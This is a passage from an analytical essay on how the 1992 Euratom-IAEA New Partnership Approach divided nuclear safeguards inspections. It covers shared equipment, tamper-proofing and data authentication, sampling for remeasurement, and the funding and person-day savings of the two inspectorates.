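Separate budgets may have made the duplication easier to ignore, because each body paid only for its own inspectors and neither had to justify the combined cost. The IAEA still had a reason to economise, since it could have used its 3,000 person-days elsewhere. Euratom had less reason to, because cutting its own effort at a plant could have led to more IAEA visits there. These incentives follow from the agreement's terms, but Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not cite budgets as a cause of the duplication.

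There is better evidence that the arrangements were hard to renegotiate. In 1979 the Commission chose to leave the outdated rules on inspection effort unchanged, and the agreement had been in force for 14 years when the Liaison Committee set up the working group that recommended replacing both regimes.

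## How the New Partnership Approach divided the inspections

Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner for energy, signed the New Partnership Approach in Brussels on 28 April 1992. The agreement replaced the observation regime and the joint teams. It set out principles, but the two inspectorates still had to work out what their staff would do at each type of plant.

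Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on the principles quickly. The September 1991 working group finished the following spring. Thorstensen and Chitumbo date its reports to April 1992, while Mildenstein's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency dates its recommendation to March. Either way, both sides signed within weeks.

One likely reason for the speed is that the partnership did not change the text of the 1973 agreement, so governments did not have to ratify an amendment. The IAEA listed the partnership under "rationalization and administrative streamlining", along with greater use of its regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo.

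Blix still had to reassure the IAEA's other members. In June 1992 he told the Board of Governors that he assumed they would accept a genuine partnership, but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". His main condition was that the IAEA have access to all the information it needed and be able to draw independent conclusions.

A technical group from both bodies began working out the details in July 1992. In early November 1993, according to Hansard (1993), the British minister Eggar told Parliament that the partnership had made considerable progress but that negotiations were still under way. On 26 November, the two sides agreed on revised procedures for the Liaison Committee, after the April 1992 agreement had called for a review of the committee and its subsidiary bodies. In early 1995, almost three years after the signing, the new arrangements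 still did not cover some types of plant.

### One job, one person

The central rule of the partnership is "one job, one person". One inspector, from either Euratom or the IAEA, performs each inspection task, and quality checks allow the other inspectorate to rely on the result.

Euratom later said that joint teams had often followed this rule already, and that the 1992 agreement made it formal. The change was bigger at plants under the observation regime, where visiting IAEA inspectors would now do some of the work instead of watching. If there was no job for an IAEA inspector, the agency had less reason to send one.

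The rule applies only to work the two bodies share under the 1973 agreement. Mildenstein explains that the two bodies agreed to keep this work separate from Euratom's activities under its own treaty. Euratom therefore still has to check for itself, for example, whether an operator has kept to the conditions attached to imported uranium.

Each body also kept the right to decide which activities it needs for its own conclusions, so sharing can save work only on tasks that both need. Suppose Euratom needs eight tasks done at a plant and the IAEA needs seven, with six tasks common to both. Working together, they would perform nine tasks instead of 15: the six common tasks, two that only Euratom needs and one that only the IAEA needs.

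Thorstensen and Chitumbo maintain that the IAEA could save money without delegating the inspection activities essential to its objectives. That is hard to accept literally, because the rule allows a Euratom inspector to take a measurement on which the IAEA will rely. Their claim is more convincing if delegation means giving up control over what to check and what to conclude, since the IAEA kept both decisions. Blix's condition also concerned information and conclusions, and he did not insist that IAEA staff take every measurement. But a government that counted measuring among the IAEA's "safeguards tasks" could reasonably have objected to the arrangement.

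The arrangement also required inspectors from either body to be competent. Thorstensen and Chitumbo credited Euratom's technical capabilities with making the partnership workable. Its staff could prepare sampling plans, measure material, evaluate an operator's accounts and follow up discrepancies. It also had laboratories, facilities for checking seals and its own training. Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought the IAEA could extend parts of the approach to other regions with similar capabilities, and the agency was already testing some of the procedures elsewhere.

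### How two bodies share one inventory verification

A physical inventory verification at an imaginary fuel plant illustrates the rule. The plant holds 200 drums of low-enriched uranium, which three inspectors take four days to check. One weighs drums, one uses a radiation detector and one examines the records. The table shows which parts of the procedure are documented and which are only illustrative.

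| Stage | What happens in the example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advance information | The operator sends details of planned production, shipments and receipts. | Documented |
| Joint planning | Euratom needs measurements of 30 drums and the IAEA needs 40. They choose one random sample of 40 to serve both. | Joint planning is documented; the numbers and the choice of the larger sample are illustration |
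| Assigning tasks | One Euratom inspector weighs the drums and another examines the records. An IAEA inspector uses the detector. | The rule of one person per job is documented; this allocation is illustration |
| Quality checks | The IAEA inspector reweighs a few drums, and a Euratom inspector repeats a few detector readings. | The need for quality checks is documented; these particular checks are illustration |
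| Laboratory analysis | The inspectors take one set of uranium samples for both bodies. | Shared analysis is documented; the single set is illustration |
| Records | The inspectors enter their results in common working papers, and each body receives a complete copy. | Illustration, based on the earlier rules for joint teams |
| Conclusions | Each body evaluates the results and reaches its own finding. | Documented |

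The three main jobs take 12 person-days, eight for Euratom and four for the IAEA. If the quality checks add one person-day for each body, Euratom spends nine and the IAEA five, or 14 in total. Under the observation regime, three Euratom inspectors and three IAEA observers would have spent 24 person-days.

The allocation of jobs also determines how the two inspectorates split the cost. If an IAEA inspector examined the records instead, the total would still be 14 person-days, but Euratom would pay for five and the IAEA for nine. Thorstensen and Chitumbo give no general ratio for dividing the jobs, though they mention equal sharing as one option for some reactor inspections.

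The two bodies can reach different findings from the same evidence because they have to answer different legal questions. For example, an operator might record some Australian uranium under the wrong supply agreement, even though every drum is present and contains the declared uranium. The IAEA may have no reason to suspect diversion to a weapon, but Euratom still has to pursue the error because it affects a commitment to a supplier.

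If the weighing itself were wrong, however, both findings could be wrong, so the arrangement depends on the quality checks.

### Different arrangements for different plants

Thorstensen and Chitumbo list 129 facilities of ten types, along with smaller locations that hold nuclear material. Research reactors and power reactors using only ordinary fuel make up two thirds of the facilities. The two officials describe the inspection pattern for three types of plant in some detail.

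| Type of plant | Number of plants | Inspection pattern | Position in early 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactor without mixed-oxide fuel | 40 | One inventory verification and three interim inspections at quarterly intervals, plus any inspections needed to verify spent-fuel shipments | Agreed; the two bodies were arranging to gain experience at selected reactors |
| Low-enriched uranium fuel plant | 4 | One inventory verification a year and at most five interim inspections | Agreed; one German plant had already reduced inspection sharply |
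| Mixed-oxide fuel plant | 3 | At one plant, four to five days of inspection a month in place of continuous presence | Planned; some equipment still had to be installed |

At a light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, one inspector from either organisation can perform the three interim inspections, or the two organisations can share them equally.

The saving per visit is small, but it adds up across many reactors. If each interim inspection took one inspector one day, 40 reactors would need 120 person-days a year. Sending an inspector from each body to every visit would take 240 person-days, or 120 for each body. Splitting the visits equally would reduce that to 60 each. The one-day length is an assumption, since Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not say how long the visits took.

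Sealed cameras record at the reactors between visits. Euratom's inspectors can install and remove the camera units on their own during interim inspections, and a device on each unit indicates its location so that the IAEA can confirm where it has been. Staff from both bodies still review the recordings together in Luxembourg.

The phrase "from either organisation" covers two legally different cases. The 1973 Protocol requires IAEA staff to attend only some of Euratom's inspections, so a Euratom inspector can easily make a visit alone. But it also provides for the IAEA to inspect at the same time as Euratom, which makes it harder to justify a visit by an IAEA inspector alone. Mildenstein warns that fully applying "one job, one person" without Euratom's involvement appears legally complex.

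At low-enriched uranium fuel plants, visits also have to cover the flow of material. A plant may ship fuel assemblies months before the yearly stocktaking, and inspectors who came only for the stocktaking would never see them. The number of interim inspections varies by plant, with a limit of five a year as long as the two bodies plan the visits to meet the IAEA's requirements. With the inventory verification, this makes at most six visits a year.

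In 1995 the two bodies were also discussing equipment that could measure finished assemblies without an inspector present. It would have let them verify every assembly leaving a plant, not just those there during a visit.

The planned reduction at the mixed-oxide plant was larger, from 300 days in a full inspection year under the 1973 agreement to 48 to 60 days a year, or four to five a month. Inspectors would still come every month, more often than to the other two types of plant. The reduction was still a forecast in early 1995, and it depended on instruments taking over work that inspectors had done in person.

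### The partnership papers

Euratom and the IAEA record these arrangements in partnership papers, which Mildenstein calls Partnership-Approach Papers. The papers cover inspections at most types of plant, as well as support work such as training, research and the joint purchase of equipment and software. The subsidiary arrangements, which are the detailed rules for applying the 1973 agreement, list the papers in an annex to their general part.

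The partnership papers rank below the facility attachments for individual plants. Mildenstein describes the papers as working documents and the attachments as legal documents, because the two bodies made the attachments under the subsidiary arrangements. She argues that the attachment should prevail if the two conflict, but she knew of no such conflict.

That may be because the partnership mostly reduced inspection. Suppose a facility attachment allows the IAEA up to 100 person-days a year at a plant, and the IAEA uses only 40 under the partnership paper. It can follow both documents, because 100 is a maximum. If the paper called for 120, however, the operator or the Commission could cite the attachment's limit. The papers' low rank would therefore matter mainly when they add to inspection.

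Changing a paper is also easier than changing the agreement, because officials of the two inspectorates can do it without asking governments to renegotiate a treaty. Mildenstein writes that the lower level of the Liaison Committee regularly reviews, updates and approves the papers, although one of her footnotes refers to approval at the high level. The old rules on inspection effort, which the Commission had been unwilling to reopen in 1979, were much less flexible.

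Joint approval probably also removed an obstacle to cutting costs. If Euratom had cut its inspections alone, it would have risked more IAEA visits, but agreeing on a new division of work let both bodies reduce their effort together.

About 20 years after the signing, the two bodies reviewed the partnership as a whole again. According to *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards*, their senior managers agreed in June 2011 to set up a "Reflection Group" to look for ways the IAEA could make better use of Euratom's system. A record from the Council of the EU dates the group to July 2010 and mentions five areas for closer cooperation. The high level of the Liaison Committee discussed the subject in Vienna on 11 January 2012.

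### Fewer inspections and fewer people at each one

The partnership saved inspection time in two ways. Inspectors stopped making some visits and measurements that the IAEA's criteria did not require, and the two bodies stopped sending separate inspectors to do or watch the same job. In principle, only the second saving needed a partner.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not measure the two effects separately, but their examples fall into recognisable groups:

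| Change | Less work to do | Fewer people for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Small facilities receive only as many inspections as the criteria require | Yes | No |
| Low-enriched uranium plants receive fewer inspections, with one inspector at each interim inspection | Yes | Yes |
| Inspectors apply "one job, one person" at inventory verifications | No | Yes |
| Inspectors abandon a labour-intensive checking method at one mixed-oxide plant | Yes | No |
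| The IAEA normally sends one inspector to interim inspections at another mixed-oxide plant | No | Yes |

Where inspections were reduced and shared at the same time, there is no single correct way to divide the savings between the two changes, because the result depends on which is counted first. Suppose a plant used to receive 12 interim inspections a year, each lasting two days, with one inspector from each body, for a total of 48 person-days. Cutting the number of inspections to five reduces the total to 20, and then using one inspector instead of two reduces it to ten. In this order, cutting inspections saves 28 person-days and sharing saves ten. If sharing is counted first, it saves 24 person-days and cutting inspections saves 14.

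Results from individual plants suggest that dropping work mattered a great deal. At one German low-enriched uranium plant, where both changes applied, the IAEA's effort fell by about 86%. At the mixed-oxide plant where the IAEA sent fewer inspectors, its effort had fallen by about 29% by 1993. The two plants differed in type and inspection needs, so the gap between these figures does not measure the effect of dropping visits. The mixed-oxide plant that abandoned the labour-intensive method is even less useful for comparison, because it was no longer fully operating.

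The two kinds of saving were also connected in practice. Once the IAEA could use results from Euratom's inspectors and from shared cameras, it depended less on what its own staff saw and could give up visits with less risk to its conclusions. It could have cut some unneeded visits before 1992, but might have found it harder to defend cutting as many.

### What changed for operators

Thorstensen and Chitumbo also expected plant operators to spend less time on inspections and face fewer conflicting demands, because the two inspectorates now used common procedures. Their account describes the benefits from the IAEA's side, cites no operators, and gives no figures for the time saved.

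The observation regime and the joint teams had already spared operators some repeated measurements and requests, so the clearest new benefit was fewer visits and fewer inspectors.

In return, operators had to give the inspectorates precise advance information about production, shipments and receipts, because inspectors now had fewer chances to see the material. For example, if a fuel plant sent a large shipment a week early without telling them, an inspector could arrive to find the assemblies gone.

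Whenever the two inspectorates dropped a visit, the operator avoided losing working time at its own expense. Neither inspectorate's count of person-days includes these savings.

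## Shared equipment and separate conclusions

Person-days also leave out the cost of equipment. Under the New Partnership Approach, both bodies agreed to replace inspectors with suitable equipment as far as possible, so plants needed more cameras, seals and automatic instruments. One shared set usually costs less than two separate ones, but each body may then have to base its findings on an instrument that the other has handled.

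### What the two bodies share

Equipment designs are the easiest thing for the two inspectorates to share. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, develops safeguards technology that both Euratom and the IAEA use. Gonçalves, Abousahl and colleagues (2014), in *The European Commission Cooperative Support Programme*, describe one such technology, an ultrasonic seal for containers of nuclear material. Each seal has a unique pattern that stays constant for years, and removing it breaks a metal link and leaves a trace. Euratom and the IAEA use different versions. As long as each body reads its own seals, they can share the development work without relying on each other's readings.

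Sharing a measurement makes the two inspectorates more dependent on each other. At European plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel, the joint inventory verifications use an on-site analyser called COMPUCEA. It determines how much uranium a sample contains by measuring how the sample absorbs X-rays. It then measures the sample's gamma rays to determine how much of that uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. If a kilogram of powder is 88% uranium, and 4% of the uranium is uranium-235, the powder contains 35.2 g of uranium-235. Inspectors get the result on site, so they can follow up a discrepancy before they leave.

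Euratom has also had permanent laboratories at two large sites, Sellafield in Britain and La Hague in France. In 2016 these laboratories did most of Euratom's analysis of samples from the nuclear fuel cycle. Both are in nuclear-weapon states, where the IAEA inspects only some civil installations, so Euratom probably needed them more than the IAEA did. Euratom safeguards stopped applying in Britain after 2020.

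Other samples, such as microscopic uranium particles that can reveal undeclared enrichment, have to go to laboratories elsewhere. The Joint Research Centre bought a mass spectrometer that measures the particles' composition, and uses it to analyse samples for both inspectorates. The IAEA installed the same model in its own laboratory in Austria. This duplicates the equipment, but it also adds capacity and lets the IAEA check results from the first machine.

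The table summarises the arrangements that Thorstensen and Chitumbo and Gonçalves and colleagues describe.

| Equipment | Purchase or development | Operation and use |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cameras at light-water reactors | The partnership provides for commonly agreed instruments | Euratom can install and remove the units; both bodies review the recordings in Luxembourg |
| Ultrasonic seals | The Joint Research Centre developed them | Each body uses its own version |
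| COMPUCEA analyser | The Joint Research Centre developed it; the centre and the IAEA each have equipment | It supports joint inspections |
| Mass spectrometer for particles | The Joint Research Centre bought it, with part of the money from Euratom's safeguards service | The centre analyses samples for Euratom, the IAEA and others |

When the two inspectorates review camera recordings together, IAEA staff see the pictures themselves and don't have to accept a summary from Euratom. Piotr Szymanski, then the director of Euratom safeguards, reported in the IAEA's *Experience of Possible Relevance to the Creation of a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone* (2011) that the two bodies had recently defined a common system for sending data directly from plants to their headquarters in Luxembourg and Vienna.

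Such a system depends on compatible equipment and procedures, which were among the aims of the research programme the two bodies agreed in 1981. *Main features of the Euratom-IAEA safeguards R and D cooperation programme* lists compatible data output, common technical procedures and the supply of reference materials. Progress was slow at first, as the two separate video systems showed. But by 2014 the programme had taken on more than 130 tasks, and the IAEA had recently approved six of the Joint Research Centre's developments for safeguards use. Eight of the 47 tasks on the programme's list that summer concerned training. Common training matters more when one inspector takes a measurement for both bodies, because the body that did not send the inspector needs to know the inspector's likely method.

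### Who pays for a shared instrument

Under Article 15 of the 1973 agreement, each body pays for its own responsibilities. This rule is harder to apply to a camera that serves both bodies than to a day's work. The two inspectorates share the cost of verification equipment, but neither Thorstensen and Chitumbo nor Mildenstein, in her article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, gives a ratio. Two parts of the European Commission co-financed the mass spectrometer, so that arrangement does not show how the two inspectorates divide costs.

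The Commission pays for much of the research. Gonçalves and colleagues explain that the IAEA's technical programme relies on voluntary contributions from its members, and that the Commission's programme is one of these contributions. The IAEA also does some of the work. For example, it has been developing more user-friendly software for COMPUCEA, which the Commission was to validate before both used it.

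Partners that share an instrument can also share the cost of maintaining and operating it. Tolk and Zendel list this as a potential saving in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (2009), but they warn that the extra protection the IAEA needs on shared equipment could cost more than the sharing saves. Tolk worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and Zendel at the IAEA, and their rules cover equipment that the IAEA shares with any partner, including states and plant operators.

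The way partners split the cost of that protection can decide whether they share at all. Suppose that separate camera systems would cost €100,000 each, while one shared system would cost €100,000 plus €60,000 for protection that only the IAEA requires. Sharing reduces the total from €200,000 to €160,000. The prices are invented, but they show the effect of two possible rules:

| Rule | Euratom pays | IAEA pays | Does each body save money? |
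|---|---|---|---|
| Split everything equally | €80,000 | €80,000 | Yes, €20,000 each |
| Split the basic system equally and charge the IAEA for the protection | €50,000 | €110,000 | Euratom saves €50,000; the IAEA loses €10,000 |

Under the second rule, the IAEA would be better off buying its own cameras, even though sharing would save €40,000 overall. That rule resembles the provision in Article 15 that makes the IAEA pay for extra measurements its inspectors request. Charging a body for its own special requirements may be fair, but it can discourage that body from joining an arrangement that would reduce the two bodies' combined costs.

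### Why the IAEA plans for a dishonest partner

In June 1992, Blix distinguished partnership from delegation and required that the IAEA obtain "the necessary degree of assurance". One way to apply his distinction to shared equipment is to ask what the IAEA would know if Euratom were wrong. The IAEA can use a camera that Euratom installed if it can check that the pictures are complete and genuine, but if it has only Euratom's statement that they showed nothing unusual, it has delegated the check.

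Tolk and Zendel note that sharing equipment may cast doubt on the independence of the IAEA's conclusions, and that the IAEA may struggle to prove that its data are genuine. A partner who knows exactly how an instrument performs, or can see its data, may also find the instrument easier to defeat.

Tolk and Zendel's solution is to design shared equipment as if the partner might cheat. Partners often find this frustrating and ask why the IAEA does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that the trust partners want would in many cases let them alter the equipment or the data. The IAEA must treat a partner as a potential adversary unless the Director General directs otherwise.

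The assumed adversary has the resources of a state. It knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret cryptographic keys, and can probably obtain a copy to practise on. It may know of unpublished software flaws, and it can make exact counterfeits of any casing it damages. It can also bring in radiation sources or shielding to make a detector give a false reading.

*An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) lists Euratom among the bodies that need a formal joint-use arrangement with the IAEA. The head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve each arrangement, and independent assessors must look for ways to defeat the equipment. Tolk and Zendel add that this assessment has to cover the equipment as the partners will use it. For example, a camera may be secure when only IAEA staff handle it, but not when someone else changes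 its battery.

The IAEA would need most of these precautions even if Euratom were not involved, because the equipment stands for months in a plant that belongs to neither inspectorate and must be protected against the operator or the state. Guarding against Euratom as well probably adds much less than the full cost of protection. Although Euratom has its own legal duty to detect diversion and its inspectors are independent of their home governments, the precautions help the IAEA defend its conclusions to governments outside Europe.

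### How the checks protect shared data

At light-water reactors, seals and location devices together let the IAEA rely on cameras that Euratom's inspectors installed on their own. In 1995 engineers were still working on a tamper-indicating device for one of the systems, so the protection was not yet complete when the two bodies began preparing to use the cameras this way.

An enclosure protects the inside of an instrument but not the cable leading out of it. To protect the data sent over the cable, the IAEA uses data authentication, a cryptographic check that the data came from the right sensor at the right time and that nobody has changed them since. Typically, the camera uses a secret key to calculate a code from each picture. If somebody alters the picture, the code no longer matches, and they cannot calculate a new one without the key. The time check prevents somebody from sending last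 week's genuine pictures of a full storage pool while removing fuel today.

Tolk and Zendel recommend including these protections from the start, because adding them to a finished design is expensive and may be impossible. The IAEA should therefore join the design work early. Tolk and Zendel also recommend keeping the area of the tamper-indicating casing small, since inspectors have to examine it for damage.

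Under the IAEA's rules, shared equipment stays under IAEA seals or common seals, and the partner may not open it unless IAEA staff are present. If an instrument fails, the partner may therefore have to wait for someone from the IAEA before repairing it. The IAEA must also approve and install all software updates. The joint-use arrangement should specify who will calibrate the equipment and do other routine maintenance.

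The partner may also have to wait for the data. The IAEA generally prefers not to share data, though nearly all joint-use arrangements include some sharing. Tolk and Zendel advise withholding measurements until the operator has declared how much material it has. Suppose a drum contains 100 kg of uranium, but the inspectors' instrument reads 99.8 kg because of measurement error. If the operator sees this reading first, it can declare 99.8 kg to match and keep 0.2 kg out of its accounts.

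Even a signal that contains no measurement can help someone cheat. If a motion sensor switches on a camera, for example, a person who can observe the signal can test how much movement triggers it. The designers must therefore disguise the signal. Tolk and Zendel also count any unencrypted data that leave a protected enclosure as shared, whether or not the IAEA meant to share them.

Inspectors can sometimes use an operator's own instruments as well. Finch and colleagues describe a device, developed at Sandia, that copies an instrument's data exactly without interfering with the plant's work. It authenticates and encrypts the copy. Engineers install it as close to the sensor as possible, so that there is less cable where somebody could change the data before the device copies them. The device was field-tested at Springfields, a British nuclear fuel site. Finch and colleagues show it connected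 to RADAR, Euratom's system for collecting instrument data automatically.

They also propose using data from the cranes and vehicles in plants that will seal spent fuel into canisters for permanent burial. A crane that lifts a fuel assembly registers its weight, so a record of weights and movements can help show whether each assembly reached its canister. Once the canister is underground, inspectors cannot verify its contents again. The operator needs the cranes anyway, so the inspectorates would mainly pay to make the data trustworthy.

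If an operator's instrument cannot meet all these requirements, the IAEA may still check whether its data are consistent with other evidence. It may also rely more heavily on the data if additional measures can establish that they are genuine.

### Errors that a seal cannot reveal

Tamper protection does not prevent errors in the instrument itself. A badly calibrated scale can send authenticated readings, and if both inspectorates use it, both will receive the same error. Before 1992, two separate measurements might have exposed the fault. When the inspectorates share equipment, someone must therefore compare the result with an independent standard or measure the item again with another instrument.

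Laboratories check their equipment and methods by measuring reference materials, which are samples whose composition is already known to high accuracy. If a laboratory gets the wrong answer, something is wrong with its equipment or method. The Joint Research Centre supplies such materials to the IAEA.

The centre also organises comparisons in which several laboratories analyse the same kind of material without knowing the certified value. Laboratories that support either inspectorate take part. In one comparison, the organisers could check each laboratory's result against a certified ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 atoms of 0.0068092, with a stated uncertainty of about 0.08% of that value.

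The IAEA still depends partly on the Commission, whose science service certifies materials that the IAEA uses to check results. If a certified value were wrong, laboratories on both sides could agree on the same wrong result. The IAEA can reduce this risk by also using standards from elsewhere and by comparing results from laboratories that use different methods. Its own mass spectrometer helps, but it is the same model as the centre's, so a fault common to that model could affect both.

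The claim that checks preserve independence is therefore stronger for deliberate tampering with recorded data than for errors in calibration or design, which both inspectorates may share without knowing it. Repeating some measurements with separate equipment is the most direct way to find such errors, and also checks the inspectors.

### How much to measure again

The IAEA's repeat measurements can be the thin layer of random samples that Fischer described in 1973. Suppose that Euratom has measured 100 items and reports that all of them are correct, but someone has falsified five. The IAEA chooses some of the items at random and measures them again. If it remeasures n items, the probability that at least one of them is falsified is:

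1 − C(95,n) / C(100,n)

There are C(100,n) ways to choose n items from all 100, and C(95,n) ways to choose them from only the 95 genuine items. The probability that the IAEA misses every falsified item is therefore C(95,n)/C(100,n), and subtracting this from 1 gives the probability that it finds at least one.

The table assumes that an inspector can measure ten items a day, so that repeating all the measurements would take ten person-days.

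| Items the IAEA remeasures | Chance of finding at least one falsified item | Additional person-days | Share of the cost of repeating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 68% | 2 | 20% |
| 30 | 84% | 3 | 30% |
| 37 | 91% | 3.7 | 37% |
| 59 | 99% | 5.9 | 59% |
| 100 | 100% | 10 | 100% |

With three person-days of work, the IAEA has an 84% chance of discovering the falsification. Including Euratom's original ten, the total is 13 person-days, compared with 20 if the IAEA repeats everything. Each additional item checked adds less assurance than the one before. The first ten items provide a 42% chance of discovery, while increasing the sample from 37 to 59 raises the chance by only about eight percentage points.

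The cost of independence therefore depends on how much assurance the IAEA wants and on the smallest falsification it needs to find. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one false item among 100, it would need to measure 90 items if only one were false, but ten if 20 were false.

These figures assume that every measurement is perfect and, as Fischer required, that the choice is purely random. To keep the choice unpredictable, the IAEA can select the items after it has received Euratom's results. If an instrument detected a falsified item only 80% of the time, measuring 30 items would give a 75% chance of discovery instead of 84%. The second instrument also must not have the same faults as the first.

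Repeated small checks can detect a falsification that recurs. If five of 100 items are false every year, inspectors who sample ten items a year have an 88% chance of finding at least one false item within four years. But they might not find one until the fourth year, which would be too late if the missing material could be in a weapon within months.

The saving is also smaller than the figure in the table. An inspector who remeasures ten drums still has to travel to the plant, and needs either a separate instrument or one whose data the IAEA can authenticate. If any result differs from Euratom's, the inspectorates have to find out whether a mistake or falsification caused the difference, and they will probably need to remeasure many of the other 90 drums.

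## Who pays, and what the partnership saved

Each inspectorate pays for its own measurements, but EU governments help finance both. Euratom's inspectors are permanent EU officials paid from the EU budget. The IAEA's inspectors are financed by its member states, including all 27 EU countries. When the two inspectorates duplicated an inspection, EU taxpayers therefore helped pay for both, while taxpayers elsewhere helped pay only for the IAEA's.

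### How governments fund the two inspectorates

The IAEA's member states pay for its regular budget. The Director General's proposed budget for 2026, given in *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), is about €439.0 million at an exchange rate of one dollar to one euro. Safeguards account for €172.4 million of this, or 39%, including capital spending.

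The IAEA divides the bill using the United Nations' budget scale, adjusted for differences in membership. The largest contributor, the United States, pays 25% instead of its UN rate of 22%. The 21 smallest contributors keep their UN rate of 0.001%, and the IAEA multiplies everyone else's rate by about 0.962. A country that pays 1% of the UN budget therefore has an IAEA "base rate" of 0.962%, and its full share of the 2026 safeguards budget would be about €1.66 million.

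Under a rule known as shielding, most IAEA members received a discount on their share of safeguards costs, and the others paid more than their base rate to cover the difference. The IAEA is now phasing the discount out. It sorted the shielded members into four groups, three of which already pay their full base rate. Members of the fourth group pay 88% of theirs in 2026, and their 25-year transition should end in 2032. Thirty-two unshielded members still make up the shortfall.

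The remaining discount involves little money. A country in the fourth group with a UN rate of 0.005% would save about €1,000 in 2026. In the IAEA's accounts for 2024, Germany, Poland, China and India each contributed about 4.41 times as much to the regular budget as to the technical cooperation fund, whereas Burkina Faso contributed 4.13 times as much. If payments to the fund follow the base rates, as seems likely from the matching ratios, only very small contributors still get a noticeable discount. The EU's share of safeguards costs should then be almost the same as its share of the whole regular budget.

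Governments also made voluntary contributions of €120.4 million in 2024 for the programmes in the regular budget, of which safeguards are only one. The United States gave €47.2 million, while EU members and the European Commission together gave about €17.5 million, or 15% of the total. The IAEA can spend voluntary contributions on safeguards equipment, software and training, but not directly on inspections, so an extra day of inspection at a fuel plant has to be paid for from the regular budget.

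Euratom had more than 130 inspectors in 2017. In 2016 its inspectors made 1,167 on-site inspections, about 60% of them jointly with the IAEA. Euratom made the others, over 450, alone, at a time when Britain was still a member. The partnership could not have saved much on those, because there was no IAEA inspector to share the work with.

The IAEA (2025) reports more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 column co-written by a former chief of staff to Hans Blix, puts the number of IAEA inspectors at about 800. Each would then average fewer than four activities a year, compared with about nine inspections for each Euratom inspector. These ratios are a poor guide to how hard either group works, because the figure of 800 may include staff who seldom inspect, and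 one visit can occupy several people for several days.

### The EU's share of the IAEA's bill

In 2024 the 27 EU members contributed €97.7 million of the IAEA's €423.3 million regular budget, or 23.1%. Germany contributed €24.9 million, France €17.6 million and Italy €13.0 million. The total includes France, even though the 1973 agreement does not cover it, because French taxpayers also help fund Euratom.

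The EU's share has probably fallen since then. The United States and China together contributed 39.7% in 2024, and The Korea Times puts their combined share at 45% in 2026. If everyone else's share shrank in proportion, the EU's is now about 21%. The calculations below use 23% because it comes from actual accounts, and the two-point difference does not change who gains.

### How far IAEA inspection fell

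The IAEA spent about 3,000 person-days a year on inspections in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states in 1990–91. By early 1995, Thorstensen and Chitumbo report, the figure was about 1,200, a fall of 60%. By their figures, three fuel plants account for 825 of the 1,800 person-days saved.

| Where the IAEA's effort fell | Before | After | Person-days saved a year | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
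| German plant making low-enriched uranium fuel | 450 | 65 | 385 | None reported |
| Mixed-oxide plant that abandoned a labour-intensive checking method | 650 | 330 | 320 | The plant was not fully operating |
| Mixed-oxide plant where the IAEA normally sends one inspector to interim inspections | 410 | 290 | 120 | The later figure is for 1993, with further cuts expected |
| Everything else | About 1,490 | About 515 | About 975 | Two large facilities had shut down |
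| Total | About 3,000 | About 1,200 | About 1,800 | |

The fourth row is the total minus the three plants, so it carries all the rounding in the other figures.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo expected more savings. They forecast a fall from about 410 person-days to 150 at one mixed-oxide plant once automatic equipment was in place. This seems to be the plant in the third row, since the starting figure is the same. If so, they expected to save another 140 person-days a year there.

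### How much of the fall was due to the partnership

Thorstensen and Chitumbo attribute the fall to the partnership "coupled with the shutdown of two large facilities", but do not say how much each contributed. A shut plant needs far less inspection with or without the partnership. The mixed-oxide plant that was not fully operating also needed somewhat less, because less material was probably moving through it.

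The best evidence for the partnership is therefore the 505 person-days saved at the other two plants, which is 28% of the total. The partnership probably saved more than that, since it also ended the observation regime and the joint teams elsewhere. How much more depends mainly on how much inspection the closed facilities used to need. The next table shows results for three guesses at that amount. The last column is calculated as if the whole saving at the partly idle plant would have happened without the partnership.

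| Assumed former IAEA effort at each closed facility | Saving left after closures | Saving left if the partly idle plant is also excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 person-days a year | 1,600 | 1,280 |
| 250 person-days a year | 1,300 | 980 |
| 400 person-days a year | 1,000 | 680 |

Based on these guesses, the partnership accounts for 38% to 89% of the fall. Judging by the 1990 figures, the true share is more likely to be towards the lower end.

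If fuel fabrication's 60% share of inspection effort also held for the IAEA alone, fuel plants took about 1,800 of its person-days. Fuel plants outside the table accounted for only about 300 of these. Even if inspection at those plants had stopped completely, at least 675 of the 975 person-days saved in the fourth row must have come from reactors, enrichment plants, stores and other facilities, which originally used about 1,200.

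That is a cut of more than half, and it happened before the partnership was fully working at such places, so the closures may explain much of it. Some of the reduction may still be due to the partnership, because the IAEA could have stopped sending observers before the detailed arrangements were ready.

Some of the partnership's own saving also came from dropping unneeded visits. The fall from 3,000 to 1,200 is therefore the most the IAEA could have saved by sharing work with Euratom, and the actual saving was probably smaller.

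### What happened to Euratom's effort

All these figures are for the IAEA. Thorstensen and Chitumbo give no figures for Euratom's inspectors before or after 1992, so the change in the combined effort is unknown. If Euratom's effort stayed the same, the two bodies together saved 1,800 person-days a year. They saved 1,200 if Euratom took over 600 person-days of work from the IAEA, and 2,400 if Euratom also cut 600 of its own.

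How Euratom's work changed depended on how each plant had been inspected before. Where IAEA staff had only observed, their absence created no extra work for Euratom's inspectors. If an IAEA inspector left a joint team, either Euratom had to take over the job or both bodies had to agree that it was unnecessary.

Joint teams inspected two of the three plants in the table. At one, the inspectorates dropped the checking method, which probably saved Euratom time too. At the other, the IAEA sent fewer people to interim inspections, and Euratom's workload may have risen or fallen.

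### What the saving was worth in money

Thorstensen and Chitumbo count the saving in person-days only. A rough conversion to money is possible, but the result depends heavily on which costs are avoided when an inspector does not travel.

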